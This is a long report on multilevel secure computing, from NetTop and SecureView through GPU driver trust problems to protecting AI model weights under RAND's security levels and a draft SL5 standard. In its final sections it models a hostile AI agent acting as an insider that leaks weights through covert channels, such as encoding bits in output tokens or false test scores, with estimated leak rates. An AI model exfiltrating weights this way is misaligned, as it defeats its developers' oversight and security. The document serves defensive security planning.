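Hewlett-Packard licensed NetTop in November 2002, and Trusted Computer Solutions followed about two years later. By 2008 intelligence agencies had "several thousands" in use. The NSA had hoped private companies would also buy NetTop and drive down its price, but this did not happen. The price per seat does not seem to be public.

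### The High Assurance Platform

The NSA wanted NetTop's successor, the High Assurance Platform, to handle data from Unclassified to Top Secret and move it between levels. General Dynamics designed it around VMware's software, according to Network Computing's *NSA Selects VMware*. InternetNews' *No Secret* reported that VMware added an interface of fewer than 5,000 lines of code, and eWeek reported a limit of six virtual machines.

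According to Dobry's *High Assurance Platform (HAP)* (2009), Dell was selling the first release of the NSA's platform by August 2009. That release separated security levels and measured its own software at startup so that a network could detect changes. The second release, then in development, would separate Top Secret from Secret or Secret from Unclassified. The third was to add transfers between levels, isolation of device drivers and a trusted display. The NSA seems to have published neither the number of machines in use nor a price per seat.

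### SecureView

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked the Air Force Research Laboratory for a workstation that it could deliver within ten months and set up for an analyst in four hours. The laboratory's *SecureView Overview* (2013) describes the result. The laboratory worked with Citrix and Intel to adapt XenClient, a Citrix product based on the open-source virtual machine monitor Xen. Xen runs directly on the hardware, whereas in NetTop, VMware ran on top of Linux.

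A SecureView computer starts in this order:

1. Intel's hardware measures the core software by computing a fingerprint of it.
2. If the fingerprint matches the one that a security chip stored at installation, the chip releases the keys to the encrypted disk.
3. Xen starts a control machine and several service machines, which handle network hardware and encryption.
4. The user's virtual machines start, one for each network.

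Each network's traffic can travel through its own encrypted tunnel, so one cable can serve all the networks. SELinux restricts the control and service machines. Intel's hardware also limits which parts of memory each device can reach, as SCOMP's Security Protection Module did in the 1980s.

The laboratory published its prices in October 2013:

| Item | Price per seat |
|---|---|
| Desktop computer | $795 |
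| XenClient XT license | $249 through the laboratory, $610 at list price |
| Continuing support | From $25 |

The lowest total is $1,069, excluding installation and optional equipment. In 1996, Sun had charged almost as much for a copy of Trusted Solaris alone. Intel estimated that SecureView would cost up to 67 percent less over its lifetime than separate machines, and 45 percent less than thin clients. Those savings are less certain because Intel made the processors that SecureView required.

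Wetsig (2022), in *AFRL-developed cross-domain access system expands across federal government*, reported that SecureView had more than 16,000 users, twice as many as in 2017. Some sites had over 30 networks on one workstation. But reliance on a commercial product nearly ended the project. Turicchi (2017), writing for a company that supplied SecureView computers, says Citrix discontinued XenClient XT soon after the release of SecureView 2.0. The laboratory could continue because Citrix had made the code public.

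### Separation kernels and the EAL6+ certificate

Xen and VMware contain too much code for anyone to verify as thoroughly as a separation kernel, the small partitioning kernel that John Rushby proposed in 1981. *Validation Report Separation Kernel Protection Profile 1.03* contrasts separation kernels with traditional security kernels that perform all of a secure operating system's trusted functions. On a separation kernel, programs inside the partitions must provide functions such as labeled files and downgrading.

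INTEGRITY-178B, from Green Hills Software, is a separation kernel that was first used in aircraft, where a fault in one program must not make another miss a deadline. A system architect writes a fixed configuration file that assigns memory and devices to each partition and lists the permitted flows between them. The kernel enforces this list without comparing classifications, so it will deliver data from a Top Secret partition to a Secret one if the architect permits that flow.

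Richards (2010), in *Modeling and Security Analysis of a Commercial Real-Time Operating System Kernel*, explains the main proof. Let *x* be the kernel's complete state, including its inputs, and let M(*x*) be the state that follows. A second model, M\*, uses a separate copy of M to calculate each element of the next state. A graph G specifies which parts of *x* each copy receives. The engineers proved that:

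M(*x*) = M\*(G, *x*) for every relevant *x*

If this is true, G includes every flow of information in the model. If G passes nothing from partition B to the copies that calculate partition A's memory, B cannot affect A in that step. But a graph that gave every copy the whole state would also satisfy the equation, so the proof shows isolation only if the graph leaves out the forbidden flows.

The engineers checked the proof with the ACL2 theorem prover. They wrote the detailed model to resemble the C code closely, because people had to compare the two by hand. The formal work covered only the parts of the kernel that did not depend on particular hardware. The hardware-dependent layer received an informal analysis.

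The September 2008 certificate was just as specific. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) applies to one version of the kernel on one circuit card with a PowerPC processor. The evaluated system had no file system, user logins or device drivers. NIAP assumed that buyers would run only programs trustworthy enough not to misuse any remaining covert channels.

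sec-certs' *Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* lists the product at EAL6+, but NIAP's report says it "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". The separation kernel profile had replaced some of the standard requirements with its own, and the kernel met the profile's standard of "High Robustness". The certificate was strong evidence of isolation on that card. It was not evidence that a product built on the kernel would handle labels correctly, or that a PC running Windows in a partition would be equally secure.

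NIAP certified a newer version in January 2011 (NIAP, *Common Criteria Certificate*, 2011), but the NSA retired the profile later that year. NSA's *NIAP and COTS Product Evaluations* mentions difficulties with maintaining assurance, the problem that had kept the highest Orange Book classes out of the Ratings Maintenance Phase. According to Aviation Today's *Relevance of Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020), the NSA still called separation kernels "sound design choices" but would no longer support certification of operating systems in general. A European consortium published its own profile in *Multiple Independent Levels of Security* (ed. Furgel and Saftig, 2016), which requires at least EAL5 augmented.

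### Transfers, screens and shared hardware

Route Fifty's reviewer found that SecureView allowed no copying between networks. A compartmented mode workstation would at least have let an analyst paste Secret text into a Top Secret document, but on SecureView she needed a separate transfer system. Rules on classified data prescribe how information may move from a higher network to a lower one (Route Fifty, *NSA develops cross-domain for the masses*, 2007). If a site makes many such transfers, its guards may need as much trusted software as the downgrading programs on an MLS system.

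Other companies sold add-ons to restore some of what users had lost. One add-on searched several virtual machines from a single window and opened each result at its original level. Another combined e-mail and calendars by copying only metadata, such as message headers, into a common view. The program that builds a combined list needs either the highest label or an exemption, as with the search results that Ames discussed in 1976. Sending a query to every level could also reveal a Top Secret search term on the Secret network.

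The software that draws the screen must also be trusted, because it has access to everything displayed, as the X server did on a compartmented mode workstation. SecureView 2.0 could show windows from several networks together by copying their pixels to the screen, with colored borders to identify the levels. Some keyboards also changed color when the user switched networks.

Virtual machines also share a processor and memory, which separate PCs do not. In 2015 the Xen project disclosed a flaw that let some virtual machines take over the whole computer. Since 2018, researchers have shown that programs can infer other programs' data by using processor features such as caches and speculative execution. Giving one virtual machine direct access to a graphics processor (GPU) adds more complicated hardware and a driver. Route Fifty's claim that there was "no danger of anything leaving its proper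 network" was therefore too strong.

### Current systems and proposals

Agencies still use these approaches side by side. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Secure, Cost Effective Access to Multiple Independent Levels of Security* advertises SecureView for reaching classified networks from home. SecureView's MOSAIC feature shows windows from several levels on one desktop. ExecutiveBiz's *Everfox Unveils Updated High Speed Guard* (2026) reports that a new version of Everfox's guard is available to federal agencies, and that the company's Trusted Thin Client is cleared to run in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

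Collins (2026), in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*, says the Air Force's AI strategy gives priority to "automated multi-level security". The service's laboratory has long used "multi-level security" as a heading for both SecureView and guards, so the phrase does not necessarily mean a return to labeled operating systems.

Qubes OS, a free system first released in 2012, is a public example of the same design. It runs on Xen and lets the user keep work, banking and risky downloads in separate virtual machines, whose windows have different colors. Network and USB drivers can have their own virtual machines, and the user can open a suspicious file in a disposable one. Copying text between virtual machines requires a special key combination. The colors help the user tell the machines apart, but they do not form a lattice of security levels, so by default she can copy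 her most sensitive text into her least trusted machine. Qubes therefore limits the damage from hostile programs but does not stop a dishonest user.

*Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)* (Neumann, 2024) instead proposes returning to MLS with better hardware, using CHERI, a processor architecture from SRI International and the University of Cambridge. CHERI programs access memory through *capabilities*, which are pointers that include their own limits and permissions. The processor stops programs from forging capabilities or extending their limits, which prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit.

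Neumann's illustrative designs, which are concepts rather than products, include an MLS separation kernel that combines CHERI with seL4, and a new MLS virtual machine monitor. Neumann, who worked on both Multics and CHERI, calls himself a "conservative optimist" but asks whether the whole idea is a "pipe-dream". He thinks the costs are insurmountable for a system open to the internet, but possibly manageable at a closed site with very valuable data. CHERI could make the trusted code harder to attack, but developers would still have to adapt applications to work with labels.

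## Can a labeled system contain a proprietary GPU driver?

An AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, normally have to be in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) for the model to run at a practical speed, and a kernel driver loads them there. A labeled operating system cannot contain a driver that runs in its own kernel, but it can contain one that runs in a separate virtual machine. A site can also give each computer a single label, so that the driver never handles data with different labels.

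### Why the driver belongs to the TCB

A Linux driver runs with the kernel's full privileges. It can read or change almost any memory, including the memory that holds SELinux's labels for running processes. It can also make the GPU copy data to or from main memory without involving the processor. An attacker who takes over the driver can therefore use an Unclassified process to read Secret data without SELinux checking the access.

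In a MITRE specification that preceded the Orange Book, Nibaldi (1979) defined the trusted computing base (TCB) as the "totality of access control mechanisms" in an operating system. A driver that only moves data might fall outside that definition, though the Orange Book's wider definition would include it. A GPU driver fits both definitions because it also helps decide which program may use which part of the GPU's memory.

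### Where the label stops

Suppose the weights are in a file labeled (Secret, {WEIGHTS}), and the program that runs the model has the same label.

1. The program opens the file. SELinux compares the two labels and allows it.
2. The program reads the weights into a buffer in its own memory, which the kernel protects from other processes.
3. The program opens the GPU's device file, through which it sends requests to the driver. SELinux compares the program's label with the label of the device file.
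4. The program asks the driver to copy the buffer. The driver finds the buffer in main memory and gives its addresses to the GPU.
5. The GPU copies the weights into its own memory.
6. Tables that the driver and the GPU's firmware maintain determine which programs can reach the copy.

SELinux stops protecting the weights at step 4. It can recheck the device file at each request, but it performs no label checks inside the GPU. The tables in step 6 record which program may use a block of memory but not the block's classification, so if a flaw gives an Unclassified program access to a Secret block, no label check will prevent it.

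The device file also needs a label. SELinux lets a program write to a file only if their labels are equal, so only Secret programs can use a GPU whose device file is labeled Secret. To share the GPU between levels, a site has to exempt the device file from this rule and rely on the driver to keep the levels separate.

Large models create another gap because they run on GPUs in several computers. Network cards can read GPU memory directly and send its contents to another machine without using the kernel's ordinary network code. NetLabel works in that code, so it cannot label this traffic.

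### What reviewers can inspect

AMD's kernel driver had grown to over six million lines by Linux 7.0, about 15 percent of the kernel's source code, according to *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code In Linux*, a news summary from February 2026. About 5.2 million of those lines are code, and the rest are comments and blank lines. The driver is more than a hundred times the size of Multics' ring 0, which was already too large to verify.

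The comparison overstates the difficulty because most of the driver's recent growth comes from automatically generated header files, which mainly describe hardware and contain little logic. But even if only a tenth of the code needed proofs, proving that tenth would cost about $100 million at the $200 per line that seL4's developers once forecast.

NVIDIA does not seem to publish a line count for its driver, though anyone can download the open part and count it. The driver has three main parts:

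| Part | Where it runs | Source code | Can it get around the labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA and other libraries | In the user's process | Closed | No, if the kernel works correctly |
| Kernel modules | In the kernel | Open and proprietary versions | Yes |
| GSP firmware | On a small processor inside the GPU | Closed | Yes, for data on the GPU |

The driver's closed libraries matter least for label enforcement because they run with the user's label. The system can treat them as untrusted code, like the Trojan horse in the text formatter. Publishing their source would help reviewers find bugs, but enforcing the star property does not require it.

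NVIDIA recommends the open kernel modules for every GPU that supports them, so "proprietary" now describes only part of the driver. The open and proprietary modules come from the same underlying code, which NVIDIA processes before publishing the open version. The open modules still need the closed GSP firmware. In *Open Source?* (2025), cypherpunks2, a reader of the Linux news site LWN, explains that NVIDIA moved code for low-level control of the GPU into this firmware. Reviewers can therefore see the requests the kernel module sends to the firmware, but not the code that carries them out.

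All the parts must also come from the same release, as NVIDIA noted when it announced the open modules. A site therefore cannot keep a kernel module it has reviewed and install only the new firmware. AMD's open driver also loads closed firmware onto the GPU.

### Data left on the GPU

The Orange Book required systems of class C2 and above to remove access to old data before giving storage to a new user. The National Computer Security Center's *Object Reuse Guide* traces this *object reuse* rule to penetration tests between about 1969 and 1973. Testers found that systems often did not clear a user's working memory at the end of a session. The next user might see the contents by accident, or a curious user could request memory repeatedly and search it.

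The evaluators disagreed about when to erase old data, and the guide accepted both positions. However, a system that waited until the next program received the memory had to protect the data until then. A designer could also leave the old data in place if the new owner could read only what it had written.

On a GPU, the rule would require the system to clear the main memory that holds the weights, along with registers, caches, the small fast memory that groups of calculations share, and the tables that control access. It would also cover copies left in main memory during a transfer. The National Computer Security Center warned that designers often forgot registers that were new or that system programmers seldom used, such as those in floating-point coprocessors.

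Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security company Trail of Bits reported a modern case of this mistake in *LeftoverLocals* (2024). On some GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, one program could read what another had left in the fast shared memory. On an AMD card, they recovered enough data to reconstruct a language model's answers to another user. They did not find the flaw on the NVIDIA GPUs they tested. AMD planned a mode that would clear this memory between programs, but administrators would have to turn it on.

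The guide also warned that a device with its own memory could be difficult to clear. The operating system could send a clearing command if the device had one. Otherwise, switching the power off and on worked for some equipment, but the guide said the device would more likely have to enforce the rule itself. For a GPU, this means relying on firmware that the buyer cannot inspect.

### Flaws in recent NVIDIA drivers

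NVIDIA's bulletin of September 30, 2026 listed 114 vulnerabilities. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) breaks down the driver flaws, which affected the kernel modules and the firmware, among other parts. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) gives the totals used to calculate, by subtraction, the figures for the vGPU software, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines. The May figures come from ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを*.

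| Bulletin | Software | Flaws | Critical | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Driver | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| September 2026 | Driver | 98 | 0 | 63 | 35 |
| September 2026 | vGPU software | 16 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the May bulletin also covered two flaws in the vGPU manager. The shorter January bulletin, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026), lists five flaws, four of them rated high according to Multiplayer.it's *NVIDIA*.

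The number of known flaws depends on how hard people look for them, so the increase does not show that the driver got worse between May and September. The counts also combine Windows and Linux, so no single computer had all 114. Still, with dozens of serious flaws in one bulletin, the remaining code probably contains more.

Some of the May flaws affected the separation that labels depend on. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, describes improper access to GPU resources through the kernel part of the driver. Another flaw could leak sensitive memory on Linux, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24198*, though exploiting it required an advanced attacker.

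Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rated all 15 of the May flaws low severity, presumably because an attacker first needed access to the computer. That requirement offers little protection on a multilevel system, which is supposed to withstand hostile programs that its own users run.

Operators of shared research computers took the May flaws seriously for the same reason. EGI SVG's *HIGH risk Nvidia driver vulnerabilities* (2026), an advisory for European research computing sites, called for urgent action on machines open to unprivileged users. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to another research computing network, rated the flaws high and described those in the Linux driver as the most relevant to its members. A labeled site would also have to install fixes for such flaws quickly, and each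 fix would change code that its evaluators had approved.

### One label for each GPU or computer

If a GPU only ever holds data with one label, its driver and firmware don't have to keep labels apart inside it. But as long as the computer handles several labels, the driver stays in the TCB because it runs in the same kernel as everything else. To avoid this, a site has to give the whole computer one label. A flaw in the driver can then expose only data at that label, and the storage servers, networks and guards that connect the computers have to keep the labels apart.

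Reserving servers for one classification level doesn't slow the GPUs, but it can leave them idle. If a site reserves 50 of its 100 servers for Secret work and that work needs only 30, the other 20 reserved servers cannot run Unclassified jobs. The Pentagon had complained about the same waste before it bought Multics.

A site can reduce the waste by moving computers between labels, as agencies did in the 1960s, but then the object reuse rule applies again. The modern American version of the rule, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, also covers encrypted leftover data but exempts components with only one user or role. Turning off the power clears the GPU's working memory but not anything a hostile program has written to the firmware chips, so the site also has to check those.

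Agacayak's thesis, *Analysis of mechanisms for TCBE control of object reuse in clients* (2000), relied on trusted hardware added to ordinary workstations on a multilevel network to keep sensitive data from surviving a change of session or level. A GPU server would need something similar if its owner did not trust the existing firmware to clear the data.

### A virtual machine behind an IOMMU

A site can also give an entire GPU to a virtual machine with one label and run the driver inside that machine, so the host's kernel does not load it. An IOMMU, which limits the memory a device can reach, blocks the GPU from memory outside its virtual machine. SecureView used the same kind of hardware to restrict device access to memory.

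Assigning the GPU to a virtual machine with a single label takes the whole kernel driver out of the host's trusted computing base, so an attacker who controls the driver should be able to affect only that label. The host still needs a correct virtual machine monitor and a correctly configured IOMMU. The GPU's firmware also has to clear all state left by the previous virtual machine before the host gives the GPU to one with a different label.

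Passing a GPU through to a virtual machine usually reduces its speed only slightly, because the GPU performs its calculations as it would without one. *GPU Passthrough Performance* (Walters et al., 2014) reports 98 to 100 percent of normal speed with Linux's KVM monitor and 96 to 99 percent with Xen and VMware. The hardware tested is now old, and moving data between GPUs matters more for today's large models. If GPUs in one computer belong to different virtual machines, the administrator has to route direct traffic between them through the IOMMU, which slows it down.

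Sharing one GPU between virtual machines gives up much of this protection, because NVIDIA's vGPU manager has to run on the host and keep the virtual machines apart. The critical flaw in September 2026, which scored 9.9 out of 10, was in the Linux version of this manager. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23284* (2025) describes an earlier flaw that a malicious virtual machine could use to attack the manager, and NVIDIA fixed another in January 2026. A site whose virtual machines hold different labels should therefore give each its own GPU.

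### Confidential GPUs

An IOMMU protects the host from the GPU and its driver. Confidential computing protects a virtual machine from the host, including the people who administer it. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and a GPU in confidential mode blocks outside access to its own. NVIDIA introduced this mode with its H100 processor. Before the owner of the weights releases them, the two sides go through a process called *attestation*:

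1. The GPU computes a fingerprint of its firmware.
2. It signs the result with a private key that NVIDIA built into the chip.
3. A verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with NVIDIA's published values. It also checks a similar report on the virtual machine.
4. If everything matches, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights.
5. The driver encrypts the weights again for the trip to the GPU, which decrypts them in its protected memory.

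The host's operating system, monitor and administrators are then no longer part of the TCB for keeping the weights secret. The driver inside the virtual machine still is, because it handles the weights before encrypting them, and so are the GPU and its firmware. Attestation shows only that NVIDIA approved the firmware version, which may still have flaws. Such a check would not have caught Karger and Schell's trap door, because Honeywell itself delivered it.

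Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data on its way to and from the GPU. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), Zhu and colleagues found a slowdown of less than 7 percent for most typical language model queries and almost none for the largest models. These results cover running a model, not training one across many computers, which moves far more data.

Physical access remains a weakness. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which someone attaches equipment to a server's memory and extracts secret keys from processors with this kind of protection. The attacker could then use these keys to undermine the attestation of confidential GPUs. An operator that doesn't trust its own staff would therefore still have to guard the machine room.

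Attestation also checks only the software and does not verify clearances. If an approved program in the virtual machine writes the weights to an ordinary file or sends them over the network, encryption does not stop it. The site still needs labels inside the virtual machine or a guard at its network connection to enforce the star property.

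## What do the costs and delays imply for AI labs?

AI developers face a version of the problem posed by the spy's text formatter on a shared computer. A thief would want the file that holds a model's weights, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A cleared engineer might copy the weights to a place that outsiders can read, or a program running with the engineer's authority might copy them without the engineer's knowledge. The research organization RAND, whose 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* supplied the vocabulary for most later work, knew of at least one leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

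That program may now be an AI agent. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, consider a trusted AI system that causes harm to achieve its goals and treat it as an insider. In Bell and LaPadula's terms, such an agent is an untrusted process acting for a cleared user. The star property would stop it from copying weights to a lower label even if nobody suspected it. The same rule would restrict a dishonest engineer's programs, but the engineer could still walk out with a disk, misuse a trusted subject or abuse administrator powers.

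### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and set out five security levels (SLs), each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights; access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers; outside security reviews |
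| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through approved interfaces; several people authorize sensitive actions |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations of leading state agencies | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; formal verification of key hardware |

RAND's threat model for SL2 excludes insiders, so a developer worried about them needs at least SL3. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

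At SL3, even authorized staff may not read the weights directly. RAND suggests three ways to let them work:

- **Reviewed functions.** Researchers call functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. The review has to consider repeated calls, because an engineer could use a function that returns one weight at a time to collect them all.
- **A cap on output.** Researchers run any code they like on a server that limits how much data can leave.
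- **An isolated room.** Researchers work freely on computers with no outside connections, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

The reviewed functions serve as trusted subjects, and the isolated room resembles the guarded computer rooms of the 1960s. The cap has no close counterpart in the Bell-LaPadula rules. It allows some leakage but is meant to make the theft take too long to be useful.

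### How slow is slow enough?

RAND advises developers to plan for a thief who needs much less than the full model file, since the thief could store each weight in four bits or take only part of the model. For a one-terabyte model, this implies assuming that 100 gigabytes or less would be enough. The table applies several limits to a theft of that size.

| Limit on output | Time to copy 100 GB |
|---|---|
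| 100 bits per second, above which the Orange Book considered a covert channel fast | About 250 years |
| 400 KB an hour, RAND's example for a server | About 29 years |
| 1 GB a month, RAND's example for one researcher | About 8 years |
| 1 GB a month for each of 50 researchers | 2 months |

RAND also suggests, as an example, that 50 accounts might have such a quota. The last row would apply if one hostile AI agent worked for all 50 researchers. RAND's other suggestion is to keep total output below 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which would allow only 10 GB a year for this model. A lab would therefore need a cap on the total as well as individual quotas.

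In the 1980s, vendors of B2 to A1 systems had to do expensive searches for covert channels because even a slow one could reveal a short military secret. Model weights are so large that a channel of 100 bits per second is almost useless for stealing them. But that channel could transmit a 256-bit encryption key in under three seconds, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights could then decrypt it, so labs still have to look for slow channels that could leak their keys.

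RAND's experts disagreed about caps. Some thought caps were extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. The experts also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to weights. Some wanted a number in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

### What developers have disclosed

The most detailed of these company disclosures came from Anthropic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The company said it used more than 100 security controls, including:

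- approval by two people for access to weights
- a list of programs allowed to run on staff computers
- stricter procedures for changing software
- preliminary limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights

Security systems could block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested a theft. Anthropic's bandwidth limits were not yet as strict as it wanted, but it expected eventually to set them low enough that a thief would have great difficulty removing the model weights before someone noticed. It also found that introducing the limits forced it to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. In the full report, Anthropic predicted that its first implementation "will almost certainly not be perfect".

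ASL-3 mainly defended against non-state attackers. It covered basic insider risk but not sophisticated insiders or those recruited by a state. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which established these standards, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

OpenAI's public statement was much less specific. The company told VentureBeat, in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, that it gave outsiders access through an application programming interface (API) so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". An API lets customers send requests to a model without receiving a copy of it. The statement, made around the time of RAND's 2023 interim report, does not cover controls on OpenAI's own staff.

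In the May 2025 talk *Security*, a leader of the task force described below said that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. That would fall short of SL2. The speaker did not name the labs, so the remark is weak evidence about any one company.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is a nonprofit project that aims to make RAND's highest security level achievable by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the project's first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in March. They assume an adversary with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former one from Google DeepMind, contributed to the draft, but this does not commit the companies to adopting it.

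The draft describes two networks, one inside the other. The outer SL5 Network has no connection to the outside world. Inside it are *Weight Enclaves*, groups of computers with direct access to the weights:

1. Developers test and sign every program before it enters an enclave. Nobody may write and run code interactively there.
2. Training jobs and other programs that need the weights run inside.
3. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave for the outer network.
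4. Anything too large for that limit leaves on encrypted physical media.

At least two people must approve operations on the weights, and one of them must hold the highest of five staff sensitivity levels. Two such people must also be present in the rooms with the equipment. This adds physical control to the division of duties that the Orange Book required only within the software.

Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned AI model as a distinct kind of insider, although they leave measures specific to that threat to later versions. They do address one likely case, where a model designs and runs its own research experiments. The experiments run in confined machines on the outer network, so code the model has just written has no direct access to weights. But the model runs inside the enclave, so its code has to cross the boundary as output.

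The plan would be burdensome for researchers. Each enclave must be in a single building, and enclaves may not be connected by network. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. They speculate that sites could instead exchange training updates once a day on physical media.

Besides writing, the task force is building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs, according to MATS, a research training program. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. Neither amounts to a working SL5 data center.

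### Does anyone ask for labels?

RAND's summary tables for the five levels do not list a labeled operating system or mandatory access control. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to the government's rules for Top Secret compartmented information, but an agency can satisfy those rules with a separate network instead of a multilevel system.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft as additions to a catalogue of controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They selected the catalogue's control on information flow but not its mandatory access control. They used the information flow control mainly for data coming in from outside, which must wait in a separate area until it passes screening because it might contain text or code meant to corrupt a model. This is closer to Biba's integrity rules than to Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, with the screening program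 acting as a trusted subject. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a later version could still add labels.

Luis Cosio, one of its authors, described something closer to labels in an online comment under the name luiscosio. A lab would mark its weights, training data, test sets and tools by sensitivity. Each mark would determine who could use an item, where it could run and what the lab had to log. This resembles marking paper documents. The scheme could become mandatory access control if the operating system compared the marks at every access, but Cosio did not propose that.

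The SL5 design instead uses separate machines for each sensitivity level, the multiple single-level approach that agencies adopted after labeled workstations. It has the same weak point, because people still need results from the more sensitive machines.

### A cluster with three labels

Suppose a lab does use labels. It gives everything a customer may see the label Unclassified, and puts its code, training data and staff logs at (Secret, no categories). The weights, and every program that reads them, are at (Secret, {WEIGHTS}). The two Bell-LaPadula rules then have these effects:

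| Flow | Result |
|---|---|
| The training job reads training data | Allowed, because it reads from a lower label |
| The training job saves new weights | Allowed, because the labels are equal |
| The training job writes error rates to the staff log | Blocked without a trusted subject |
| The evaluation job reads the weights | Allowed |
| The evaluation job writes test scores to the staff log | Blocked without a trusted subject |
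| The public API sends a customer's question to the model | Allowed by the star property |
| The model's answer returns to the public API | Blocked without a trusted subject |
| Any of these jobs copies weights to a public file | Blocked |

The question traveling up to the model may still need special software, because ordinary network programs expect a reply.

The lab can make the trusted subject for test scores small. The trusted subject might accept up to 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each, once an hour, and reject everything else. A hostile evaluation job could then encode at most 4 KB of weights an hour in false scores. At that rate, copying 100 GB would take almost 3,000 years. But researchers would also want to read the model's answers, and text can hold much more hidden data.

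The public API is harder to protect because the lab sells the answers and so must let them leave the cluster. A trusted subject can limit their length and reject anything that does not look like ordinary text, but it cannot detect whether a hostile program inside the cluster chose certain words to encode weights. Ames noticed the same problem with message numbers in 1976.

If the service produces 10 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and a hostile program hides one bit in each, the program can leak 1.25 GB a day, or 100 GB in 80 days. But an accomplice has to receive the answers, and an ordinary customer who buys 1 percent of the output would need about 22 years to collect 100 GB. Limits on each customer therefore matter more here than the label check, and RAND asks for such limits from SL3 upward. They would fail if the accomplice could open many accounts or read the company's records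 of all answers.

Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by not using the SL5 Network to serve the public. They intend it for research, training and internal use. For internal use, they suggest reducing the output before it reaches the boundary. The enclave could combine results, remove the model's intermediate reasoning, or send only a plan for a less capable model to carry out.

In this example, labels would do little inside the enclave, because every program there reads weights and would therefore have the same label. Label checks are useful at the boundary, where a few small programs control what may leave, as guards do between classified networks.

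### Evaluation time and release cycles

Even at EAL4, evaluations took 9 to 25 months in the mid-2000s, and the software that AI labs depend on changes much faster than that.

| Event | Typical interval | Occurrences during 9 to 25 months |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's deadline for security updates on production systems at SL2 | 21 days | 13 to 36 deadlines |
| New version of the Linux kernel | 9 to 10 weeks | About 4 to 11 |
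| NVIDIA's 2026 security bulletins for its GPU drivers | About 4 months | 2 to 6 |

A lab that waited for a complete evaluation of each version would violate RAND's basic advice on updates many times over. If it installed the updates, it would no longer be running the evaluated version. Disconnecting the cluster reduces the danger from outside attackers, but a hostile program already on it could exploit a known flaw in an old driver.

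A lab can replace an accelerator's driver in an afternoon but cannot add memory isolation to a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues want labs to put such features into purchase contracts while manufacturers are still designing the hardware. They found that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on protection in the main processor to isolate memory, whereas the draft requires the accelerator to control isolation itself. By the time a lab receives a chip with the right features, developers may already be planning for the next generation.

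The task force wants labs to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is less time than the fastest EAL4 evaluation in the range above, so most of the work has to happen beforehand. The draft also lets a company's own security officer approve each site without an outside evaluation, although the task force has asked whether private approval provides meaningful assurance. Self-approval avoids the long wait for outside evaluators, but it also means that they don't independently search for flaws.

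The draft does require independent validation for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings, with two devices from different suppliers on each link. Accepting slow evaluation is sensible here because these devices have a narrow job and seldom need new features. The hardware that caps an enclave's output would also be a good candidate for independent validation.

### How labs differ from the buyers of the 1980s

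Several obstacles that ruined the market for labeled systems would matter less to a lab. Digital and Honeywell had to recover their costs from customers, whereas a lab would build the system to protect its own property. LOCK cost $23 million, a large sum for a product with few buyers. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Without adjusting for inflation, LOCK's total cost was about 30 percent of the cost of training GPT-4 and 12 percent of the cost of training Gemini Ultra.

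A lab also has thousands of similar servers, so one tested configuration can cover many machines. It writes much of its own training and evaluation software and can adapt it to work with labels, which the publishers of office programs had little reason to do. It may need only a few labels. The cluster above uses three, while the Pentagon had to consider many compartments and allies.

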